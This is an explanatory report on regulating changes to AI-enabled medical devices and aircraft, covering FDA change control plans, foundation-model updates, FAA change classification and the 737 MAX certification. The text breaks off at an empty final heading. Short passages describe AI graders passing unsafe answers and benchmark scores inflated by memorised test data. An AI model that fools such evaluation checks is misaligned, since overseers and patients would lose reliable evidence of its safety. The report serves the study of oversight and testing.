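Researchers agree that few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but their counts differ widely. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counted only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024.

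These numbers can't all be right if the researchers were counting the same thing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. With the 28 that Almarie and colleagues found for 2024, that makes 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found for three years.

Part of the explanation is probably that Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's decision summaries by hand, while Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases to identify devices. The radiology review found 34 devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's database recorded no authorised plan although the summary described one, so anyone relying on the database would have missed them. The FDA has also made the opposite mistake, inadvertently authorising plans for two devices and later correcting its letters.

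Dabek and colleagues' figure implies about 265 AI devices a year, far more than the 168 that Almarie and colleagues counted for 2024. The rise in authorisations may explain part of the gap, but the two teams may also have started from different lists. Almarie and colleagues used the May 2025 version of the FDA's list, and if the agency added more 2024 devices later, their percentage would be too high. They may also have counted some summaries that mentioned a plan without confirming that the FDA had authorised it. The true share is uncertain, but even by the highest of these estimates, five out of six new AI devices have no plan.

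The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. Many summaries omit some of this information. Eglovitch reports that 90% of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Among those that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not notice that the software has changed.

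The radiology review scored the public documents from 0 to 8 for completeness and found an average of 5. Information on monitoring and on the thresholds that would trigger retraining was especially sparse. The full plans may contain more, since companies can withhold trade secrets from the public summaries. But hospitals often can't find out from the public record when their software will change, or how bad its performance must get before the manufacturer acts.

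### Why few manufacturers use them

Timing explains some of the low uptake. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, and 65% of the radiology devices with plans received clearance in 2025. Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are still unsure how to meet the agency's expectations. Eglovitch quotes Dabek and colleagues as concluding that "unidentified barriers" remain, since companies with different levels of experience had got plans authorised.

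Plans also require work before they bring any benefit. A company must define each change, design the tests and defend both to the FDA, possibly years before it knows whether it will want the change. A company with a device already on the market can't add its first plan through the faster Special 510(k), although it may be able to modify an existing plan that way. It therefore has to go through a longer review to avoid later ones, which is worthwhile only if it expects to make several significant changes. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that companies may prefer to wait, because there is little public evidence on whether plans save as much time as promised.

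Manufacturers also can't plan every useful change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a European proposal to adopt PCCPs, points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes. IMVARIA could specify in advance that it would add age, sex and lung capacity, but a company could not have specified an architecture that hadn't been invented yet. A request for permission to use "any better architecture" would not meet the FDA's requirement that changes be specific.

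The FDA's separate general guidance for devices without AI was still a draft when Paulsen and colleagues presented it in September 2024. Manufacturers do not have to wait for a final version, because section 515C already lets the FDA authorise their plans. Carvalho and colleagues counted 53 devices with plans by the end of 2024, and by their figures 38 of those did not use AI.

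## Medical devices built on third-party foundation models

IMVARIA developed both versions of Fibresolve, so it could test the second before replacing the first. A company that builds a device on another developer's foundation model may not be able to do this. Developers train foundation models on broad data so that other companies can adapt them to many tasks. An update to the model may therefore change every product built on it, including medical devices.

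On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor proposed policy, and the FDA states that it sets no expectations for future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Manufacturers therefore still work under the 510(k), PMA and PCCP rules.

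It is unclear whether any device of this kind is on the market yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised a device that uses generative AI. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics describes UpDoc as a language model that handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. The disagreement may be about definitions. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) reserves the term "generative AI-enabled" for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and officials may think that UpDoc's is not.

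### Why bounded tests are not enough

Researchers can validate Fibresolve by running it on enough patients and counting the errors, because they can mark each result right or wrong.

Suppose a company sells software that chats with patients recovering at home from heart surgery and tells them whether to seek emergency care. Even 20 symptoms, each present or absent, would give more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Patients also describe the same symptom in different words, leave things out and change the subject, so the company could test only a tiny fraction of the conversations its software will have. The software might also answer the same message differently on different days. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no single correct paragraph to compare an answer with.

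The intended use is also harder to define. A model that can discuss chest pain can usually discuss insulin doses too, regardless of its labeled use. The FDA noted in 2024 that it may struggle to classify a device's risk if the limits of the device's use are unclear.

In the 2026 paper, the FDA suggests assessing risk on two axes: how independently the software acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing the user, to taking action without the user. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Among the paper's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, though both are only advice.

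The FDA has not explained how these axes relate to device Classes I to III, or how much evidence each combination would require, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers therefore can't yet use the framework to determine which model updates would need approval.

### Benchmarks as a baseline

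The FDA bases its testing of these devices on how the medical profession tests doctors. Examiners can't test a trainee on every case, so they test a sample of skills and then watch the trainee work.

For a device, the exam would be benchmarking. The manufacturer would run the software through large sets of prepared cases and score its answers against criteria fixed in advance. The cases might test whether the software recognises an emergency, calculates doses correctly, stays within its purpose when a user tries to trick it, and answers reworded questions consistently. Clinical confirmation would follow, under real or realistic conditions. The manufacturer might replay messages from past patients, hire actors to play patients, or run the software alongside normal care without showing staff its answers. Only some devices would need a prospective clinical study.

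The FDA wants manufacturers to test the finished device, not the foundation model alone. The law firm WSGR explains that prompts, retrieved documents, safeguards and the user interface all affect how a device performs. So if a new model scores higher on medical exams, the maker of the heart-surgery software still doesn't know whether its product sends the right patients to hospital.

The premarket test results could then serve as the baseline for later changes. The manufacturer would "re-benchmark" the device by repeating the tests on a schedule and whenever something important changed, such as the underlying model. Because the thresholds would come from the original assessment, the tests would capture the combined effect of small losses across updates, whereas in the 510(k) system each new clearance resets the baseline.

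Re-benchmarking is less reliable if the test cases are public. The developer may have included them in the new model's training data, so the score could rise because the model has memorised the answers. The FDA acknowledges this risk and asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets. Prepared cases may also miss problems that depend on real users, such as anxious patients misreading the new model's wording of a warning. The FDA therefore suggests that independent clinicians regularly review samples of real conversations.

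Clinicians can't read every answer a model gives, so companies increasingly use a second AI model to grade the first. The FDA would expect this grader, like a human one, to be independent of the manufacturer and the model developer. But an independent grader can still pass unsafe answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of software for children's medicine in which AI graders, asked for a pass or fail, passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

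### Three sources of change

The FDA identifies three sources of change in these devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer may update or retrain its software, the model may continue to change after release, or the foundation model's developer may update it.

Ordinary change control assumes that the manufacturer decides when to make a change. When a model evolves continuously, there may be no single moment at which anyone has to classify a change. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require a manufacturer to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but performance may drift without any distinct design change. A developer's update happens at a particular moment, but the manufacturer may not know when.

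The FDA is considering responses to model changes that range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some changes in between, but *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that generative AI may change in ways a manufacturer can't fully specify in advance. Specifying changes is especially hard when another company is designing the next model. The FDA asks which changes a manufacturer should be able to handle internally but doesn't propose a test for deciding.

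### When the developer replaces the model

Suppose the FDA has cleared the heart-surgery software, which uses a hosted model. The model runs on its developer's computers, and the software sends each conversation there over the internet. The developer then replaces the model overnight with a newer one under the same name. Every patient is now using a changed device, although nobody at the device company has classified, tested or approved the change.

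The change would therefore reach patients before the company could assess whether it needed a new 510(k). The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, but makes clear that manufacturers remain responsible for the finished device.

The device company can detect a change most easily if the developer announces it, so the company should require advance notice in its contract. Without notice, it could run the same test conversations every night and look for a change in the results, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. This can expose a large change quickly, but a small one takes longer. Say the company tests 100 emergency conversations each night, and the old model gives the right advice 95% of the time. Chance alone would usually put the nightly score between 91 and 99. If the new model is right only 92% of the time, most of its scores will still fall within that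 range. Over ten nights, the expected totals are 950 correct answers for the old model and 920 for the new one. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large, so the company could detect the change by then, but patients would have been using the worse model for ten days.

If an AI model grades the device's answers, the grading model's developer may replace it too, and a stricter grader would make an unchanged device look worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If the grades on those cases shift, the grader has changed.

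Once the company knows about the new model, it can re-benchmark the device. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing any AI-guided change head-to-head with the version it would replace, using sealed cases not used in development and assessors who don't know which version they are judging. The company would set a non-inferiority margin beforehand and decide which results would make it return to the old version. This design suits a model replacement well, but only if the developer keeps both models running for a while. If the developer has already withdrawn the old model, the company can compare the new answers only with those it saved, and it can't return to the old version.

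A device manufacturer could avoid much of the trouble caused by model updates by "pinning" a version, which means using one specific release until the manufacturer chooses to move to another. It can then test each new version before releasing it in the device, as it normally would with any change. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate for pinning now. However, a model developer may keep the weights fixed and still change a safety filter or a default setting. Such changes alone made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026.

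Pinning also lasts only as long as the developer keeps running the old model. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to check whether a supplier can discontinue a model or restrict its use in health care, and whether the device company has a fallback. Once the developer stops running the old model, the heart-surgery company can refuse the new one only by switching to another supplier, using a fixed questionnaire instead or turning the software off. Another supplier's model would need the same tests as the one the company rejected, and turning the software off could harm patients who rely on it. A company that runs its own copy of a model can refuse updates indefinitely, but it must find and fix the old model's faults itself.

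This scenario bears on one of the FDA's broader questions, whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours the trade, arguing that a premarket study measures only one version, frozen months before launch. The consultancy sells help with this kind of testing, but its argument is strong here because the original study may describe a model that is no longer in use. However, monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. Lenz also doubts that the FDA would follow through, because earlier guidance allowed a similar trade for other devices, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

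### Foundation model master files

A device manufacturer often can't find out how a foundation model was built or where it performs badly, and the model's developer may not want to share trade secrets with every customer. The FDA asks whether developers could instead send this information to the agency in a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The FDA would keep the file confidential. With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in an application, and FDA reviewers could then read it.

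The FDA already accepts master files for other components. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the system for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the agency how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company.

According to Hall Render, a file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical benchmarks and for different groups of patients, and its safeguards. It might also include commitments about updates and information on whether audit logs are available. Device companies that use the same model could all refer to one file, so the FDA would not have to gather the same facts from each application.

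A master file would not authorise or clear the model for any medical use. Each device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective for its intended users and purpose.

A file might not help with updates either, because it would describe one version of the model and go out of date when the developer released the next. Only FDA reviewers would read it, so a device company might learn nothing new about the model and would still need its own contract for notice of updates and version pinning. Developers may also decline to take part, since most of their customers have nothing to do with medical devices. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks some developers might publish more about their models to attract health-care customers.

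### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS counted more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice (*GenAI*). They came from patients, health-care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The US Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include both device manufacturers and foundation model providers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis idea but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise describe similar devices differently. The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency" and wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device must perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

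The Chamber's approach would make re-benchmarking simpler, since a company could check a new model against a short list of tasks. But a new model may lose an ability that nobody thought to list. A broader test is more likely to catch that, though it costs more and makes a pass harder to define.

Before the deadline, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring after release, where she considers current standards too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience they don't always.

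The FDA has apparently not yet published a response to the comments. The government says the paper will inform future guidance, which Covington warns could be months or years away. Rules on replacing foundation models may come first from decisions on individual devices, as happened with change control plans.

Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would give the FDA new authority to evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). He invited comments on the draft until 1 December 2026.

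## Minor, major and significant changes to aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each design of aircraft, engine or propeller. Even a minor change to that design needs some form of approval, whereas a medical device maker can often ship a changed product with only a letter to file.

The baseline for changes is the aircraft's "type design", which consists of drawings and specifications, information on dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes, and the limits within which the aircraft is airworthy. It also includes any other data that engineers need to compare later products of the same type with the original, according to the regulation reproduced by the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (2009).

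A company that wants to change a type design must classify the change as minor or major, which determines how the company gets approval. It must also establish which edition of the safety rules the change has to meet, because the FAA amends those rules over the decades that a design stays in production.

### The meaning of "appreciable"

Under section 21.93 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, or anything else that affects the product's airworthiness. Every other change is major. This wording is decades old and was still in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* on 17 August 2026. A change of either kind can also fall into a further category if it may increase an aircraft's noise, emissions or fuel consumption.

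Section 21.95 allows a company to get a minor change approved by any method the FAA accepts, before it sends the agency any data. In practice, the company's own authorised staff may approve the change under a procedure that the FAA agreed to earlier. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the company to submit its data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, explain how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied. A manufacturer usually receives an amended type certificate, and another company that modifies the aircraft receives a supplemental type certificate.

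Engineers and officials have long disagreed about what "appreciable" means. In 2001 an advisory committee told the FAA that an appreciable effect was more than "some effect" and meant the same as a "significant" one, and it recommended using "significant" in the rule. But "significant" is vague too, and manufacturers dispute the meaning of "significantly" in the FDA's device rule.

The FAA's draft circular *Determining the Classification of a Change to Type Design* (2009) took a different approach. A company would compare the affected system before and after the change, identify possible failures, and rate each one on a five-level scale. The scale ran from level 1, for failures with little or no effect on the flight, to level 5, for those that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. A single failure at level 4 or 5 would make the change major.

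Industry groups objected that this measured the wrong thing. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association gave the example of a mechanic who replaces a wire in the fuel system with a slightly thicker one in the same insulation. The change would be major, however little it affected the aircraft, because a fault in that system could be disastrous. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Comments on the Draft Advisory Circular* (2009) gave a more extreme example, in which a company replaces a critical part with a physically identical one from another factory. The draft method could classify this replacement as major because the new part can fail in the same ways as the old one.

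These groups represent businesses that would have had to pay for more supplemental certificates, but their reading of the regulation is persuasive. Section 21.93 concerns the effect of the change, while the FAA's scale rated the importance of the part. The FAA had a reason to consider importance, since a small mistake in a critical part can kill people. But requiring full review of every change to such a part would also delay harmless changes.

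The draft defined an appreciable effect as one that would "invalidate previous compliance to certain applicable airworthiness standards". The suppliers' group also criticized this definition as circular, because the classification itself decides whether the company needs a new certificate. That criticism is only partly fair, since engineers can often determine whether an old test result still applies without first deciding what type of approval they need. The bigger problem is that the definition referred to "certain" standards without identifying them.

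MARPA's *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major / Minor Changes in Type Design*, from the trade association for makers of replacement parts, also objected that the draft would make companies prove that an obviously minor change was minor. MARPA argued that the regulation required no written analysis and that if the FAA disagreed with a company's decision, the FAA had to prove it wrong. It cited cases from 1987 and 2002 in which the agency had failed to do so. On this reading, aviation law was in one respect looser than device law, which requires the manufacturer to record why it did not file.

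On 1 April 2010, the FAA emailed commenters to say that it would rewrite the circular and publish a new draft later that year, as AviationPros reported in *FAA Withdraws Major Design Change Guidance for Overhaul*. The regulation still does not define "appreciable".

The FAA has since settled part of the question for large airliners. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to give the agency "safety critical information". This includes details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a crew command, and any failure the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results. *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, a 2023 FAA draft policy, states that a manufacturer may not treat a change as minor if it would materially alter this information. The FAA issued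 the final policy on 20 November, according to Just Helicopters.

The 2023 policy also considers the severity of a failure, but it avoids the main fault of the 2009 draft. An identical replacement part for a critical system could remain a minor change because it would not materially alter what the manufacturer had told the FAA about that system. A software revision that gave the system more power over the aircraft's controls would materially alter that information, so it could not remain a minor change.

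### Old rules or new ones

A new type of aircraft must meet the safety rules in force when its maker applies for a certificate. If the maker could keep modifying that aircraft indefinitely under the original rules, it could sell a largely new machine that met only decades-old standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency adopted the changed product rule, section 21.101, in 2000 because small approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original products.

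By default, the rule requires a change, and every area it affects, to meet the requirements in force on the date of the application. The rest of the aircraft can stay under the old ones. How far a company can depart from this default depends on a classification separate from minor and major. The FAA explains this classification in a circular, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), which it still listed as active in May 2026.

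| Classification | When it applies | Consequence | Example for a large airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Most of the existing evidence of compliance no longer applies | The company needs a new type certificate | Replacing four wing-mounted engines with two |
| Significant | The change fails at least one of three tests | The latest rules apply to the change and the areas it affects, with exceptions | Lengthening the passenger cabin |
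| Not significant | The change passes all three tests | The old rules may still apply if they are adequate | A new interior in a cabin of the same length |

All minor changes are automatically classed as "not significant", but many major changes are also not significant. For example, a new cabin interior may need a great deal of data and the FAA's approval without bringing the aircraft under newer rules.

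The three tests apply to the aircraft as a whole. A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, as when a company adds a cargo door to the main deck. It is also significant if the aircraft no longer has the same principles of construction, as when composite materials replace metal in the primary structure, or if the change invalidates the assumptions used for certification, as when a company converts an aircraft designed for runways to land on water.

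The FAA sets numerical thresholds for some common changes to large airliners. An increase of more than 10% in design weight, engine thrust or cabin pressurisation is significant. The company proposes a classification, but the FAA makes the final decision, which is a much stronger check than a letter to file.

Even when a change is significant, the company can ask to use older rules for some of the affected areas. It has to show that complying with the latest rule would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. Suppose a company fits new wingtips and has to add a few fasteners to the fuel tanks. The fasteners have sealed caps that protect against lightning better than the old rule required, but not as fully as the latest rule requires. The FAA may accept them if the company shows that full compliance would add little safety. A record of safe service can support the argument,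 but not if the FAA wrote the new rule to correct a fault in that design.

"Impractical" means that the cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety. A company can't justify the exception by citing its own small budget or the cost of revising its drawings. The exception still rests on a judgement, and the FAA acknowledges that clear criteria for it are difficult to specify. Because of the exception, an aircraft can be subject to a mixture of rules from different decades.

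Companies can't go back to rules older than those in the existing certificate, and the FAA can require newer ones whenever the old ones are inadequate. For example, an old airliner's rules might not cover lightning protection for electronics. If a company installs a flight-critical electronic display of airspeed and altitude, the display must meet the modern lightning rules even though the change is not significant.

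### Two avionics upgrades

The FAA agreed its published examples with the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada and the EU. Two of them concern avionics, the electronic systems that pilots use to fly and navigate.

The FAA classifies a comprehensive upgrade from federated to highly integrated avionics as a significant change. In a federated system, each function generally has its own equipment, such as one computer for the autopilot and another for navigation. In an integrated system, several functions share computers and data connections. The upgrade is significant because it invalidates the assumptions used for certification, even though the aircraft keeps its shape and metal structure and so passes the tests for general configuration and principles of construction. For example, the original engineers could assume that the autopilot's computer would keep running if the navigation computer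 broke, but that may no longer hold when the two functions share computers.

Suppose instead that the aircraft already has integrated avionics and the manufacturer replaces them with another integrated system. The FAA classifies this change as not significant, because the assumptions behind one highly integrated system should also hold for another. The classification would be the same even if the manufacturer replaced every computer and rewrote all the code, because it depends on whether the reasoning behind the original approval still holds.

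This has a weakness, because two integrated systems can share computers in different ways, and the new one may introduce a failure that the old one could not have had. The company still has to show that the new system complies, but it may do so under the older rules. The FAA's entry for a similar replacement in small aircraft is stricter. That change counts as not significant only if it does not affect the design philosophy, the crew's workload or the way pilots interact with the system.

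Similar caution applies to controls. The FAA considers that a touchscreen typically leaves the original assumptions intact, while voice control would probably invalidate them.

### How earlier changes count

When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it also considers relevant earlier changes. In the circular's example, a company applies to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, having already increased it by 3% and 4% under the original rules. The FAA treats the application as an increase of about 12%. That would exceed the 10% threshold for a large airliner, although none of the three increases does so alone.

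The count restarts only when the company updates the affected area to meet a later edition of the rules. This baseline is stricter than the one for 510(k) devices, which moves with every clearance.

A company that plans to reach a goal through several changes must tell the FAA about all of them in its first application. The agency also assesses related changes as a group. If a manufacturer lengthens the cabin to carry more passengers, the aircraft will be heavier and may need more thrust, so the FAA would assess all three changes together. It would normally assess a cockpit upgrade made at the same time separately, because the upgrade has a different purpose.

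An aircraft's model name does not affect how a change is classified. Manufacturers choose names for commercial reasons, and the FAA notes that very different aircraft can share a name while nearly identical aircraft can have different names.

Congress asked for a review of the changed product rule in the same 2020 law. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an advisory body, completed its work in July 2026 with its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The addendum recommends clearer definitions of all three tests and new examples for the circular, though its recommendations do not bind the FAA. Under the proposed wording, the FAA would decide whether an aircraft needs a new type certificate by comparing the finished product with a "reference type design". The present wording refers instead to the extent of the proposed change. The committee also simplified its earlier definition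 of a "product level change" after a working group of aviation authorities warned that the wording might lead to fewer changes being found significant.

### Change impact analysis for software

A change to one part of an aircraft can affect unchanged parts. The FAA gives the example of adding a fuel tank, which alters how fuel moves between tanks and how the gauges measure it. The company making the change may therefore need new evidence for the entire fuel system, including the original tanks. Software engineers face the same problem, but the connections between pieces of code are harder to see.

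Developers of airborne software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that the FAA accepts as one way to show compliance. They assign software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have, and level A, for catastrophic failures, requires the most evidence. They also record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it.

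These links are the starting point for change impact analysis. Suppose a cockpit computer sounds an alert when the aircraft is 200 feet from the altitude the pilot selected, and the manufacturer wants to raise this to 300 feet. The engineers first check whether the change affects the aircraft's safety assessment or raises the software level. They then follow the links from the altered requirement to the code and tests that depend on it.

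Next, the engineers look for effects that the links may not show. They check which other components use the alert's data (data flow), which ones the alert can start or stop (control flow), and whether the new code takes longer to run and delays something else (timing). If the autopilot also uses the 200-foot signal to begin levelling off, it belongs on the list even though nobody edited its code. The engineers then repeat the relevant reviews and tests for everything on the list.

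On a shared computer, this list could grow to include most of the software unless the components are kept separate. Developers separate them through partitioning, which prevents one component from overwriting another's memory or using its share of processing time. If the altitude alert and a maintenance log run in separate partitions and exchange no data, a fault in the log should not affect the alert. The manufacturer can then change the log without retesting the alert, provided it has shown that the partitions work. The software that enforces the partitions must meet the same standard as the most critical component it protects.

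A partitioned component can still send a wrong value in the correct format. If the autopilot relies on the alert's signal, it will receive that wrong value even when the partition is working properly. The manufacturer therefore still has to analyse every permitted connection.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Change impact analysis depends on engineers being able to trace a requirement to particular code, but they generally can't trace one to particular weights in a neural network. Aviation authorities have begun to propose other forms of evidence for such software.

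The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper, and published the second issue in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers would define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on data not used to train it. EASA took this work into formal rulemaking in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

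The concept paper covers only models that developers train before approval and then freeze, so it excludes models that continue to learn in service. A manufacturer could still improve a system that recognises runways, for example, by collecting images from flights and retraining the model on the ground. The retrained model would be a design change, and the manufacturer would need approval before installing it.

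The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan and not a regulation, similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It treats their safety as separate problems. The agency intends to proceed in steps, starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. The roadmap does not provide an accepted method for certifying a system that learns in flight. The FDA is, in principle, more open to self-updating software, since it will consider change control plans for it.

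## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated approval

Employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the FAA's certification work. Federal law allows the agency to delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private persons. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, it delegates them to a unit inside a company. The company pays the unit's members, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they find, for example, that a new wing flap meets the strength rules.

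Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor set off a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft, but had not updated its safety assessment to match.

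### Why the FAA delegates

After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel noted in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate because doing so gives them a larger pool of experts. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

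The panel did not object to delegation, even on a large scale, as long as the FAA stayed closely involved, but on the MAX the agency often failed to do so. It initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how a company will show compliance, and handed over more as the project went on. It also delegated MCAS system safety documents that it had at first kept for itself.

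Members of Boeing's unit had to try to settle questions within the unit before consulting the FAA. Boeing allowed them to contact the agency directly only on technical matters, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The panel also found signs of "undue pressure" on these employees, as the FAA had in its own interviews with them. Boeing later settled two FAA cases for $1.21 million, both of which included allegations of undue pressure or interference, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

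### The MAX as a changed product

In June 2012, Boeing applied to amend the 737's existing type certificate to cover the MAX instead of applying for a new one. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and it granted the amendment in March 2017. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original design. Under the changed product rule, Boeing did not have to reassess parts of the aircraft that the changes did not affect.

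The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that FAA staff never doubted that the MAX qualified as a derivative. MCAS was part of a large project that the FAA was already certifying, so the crashes can't be explained by Boeing labelling it a "minor change" to keep it away from the regulator. The failure was in how Boeing assessed and reported a revision to MCAS during that project.

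The changed product rule did influence what engineers examined. MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed these sensors since the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they were neither a change nor an area affected by one. But a faulty sensor could affect MCAS, so the panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

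### From Revision C to Revision E

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed to meet the FAA's handling rules. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the control column feel heavier, as the rules required.

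During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to correct this. Air pushes less strongly on the stabilizer at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The maximum movement in one activation rose from about 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees.

| Version of the MCAS requirements | Content | Safety analysis found by the panel |
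|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only | Boeing analysed single and multiple failures |
| Revision D | Low speeds added during flight tests | No new analysis on record |
| Revision E | The version the FAA certified | No new analysis on record |

Boeing left its safety assessment at Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case, and so saw no need to reassess MCAS when it extended the system to low speeds. This has some logic, because a given movement of the stabilizer has more effect at high speed. But the revised MCAS could move the stabilizer about four times as far, and could do so soon after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover.

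Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a version already flew on the company's 767 military tanker. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, citing important differences between the two versions in function and implementation. In its view, Boeing should have clearly told the FAA's technical staff that MCAS was novel.

### One sensor

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Its authority was not limited enough to contain the effects of a false reading. Indonesian investigators reported in October 2019 that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor later fitted to the Lion Air aircraft.

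Boeing had analysed sensor failures only in what it took to be the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. The company already considered this catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS made a different failure more dangerous, because a single false reading could now move the stabilizer even when the other sensor was working normally.

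The safety assessment also depended on a questionable calculation. For an MCAS failure classed as "hazardous", Boeing had to show a probability of no more than one in ten million (10⁻⁷). It multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand (10⁻³) chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. MCAS could therefore fail with a probability of one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) and still meet the target. In the panel's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system was reliable enough.

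### Four seconds

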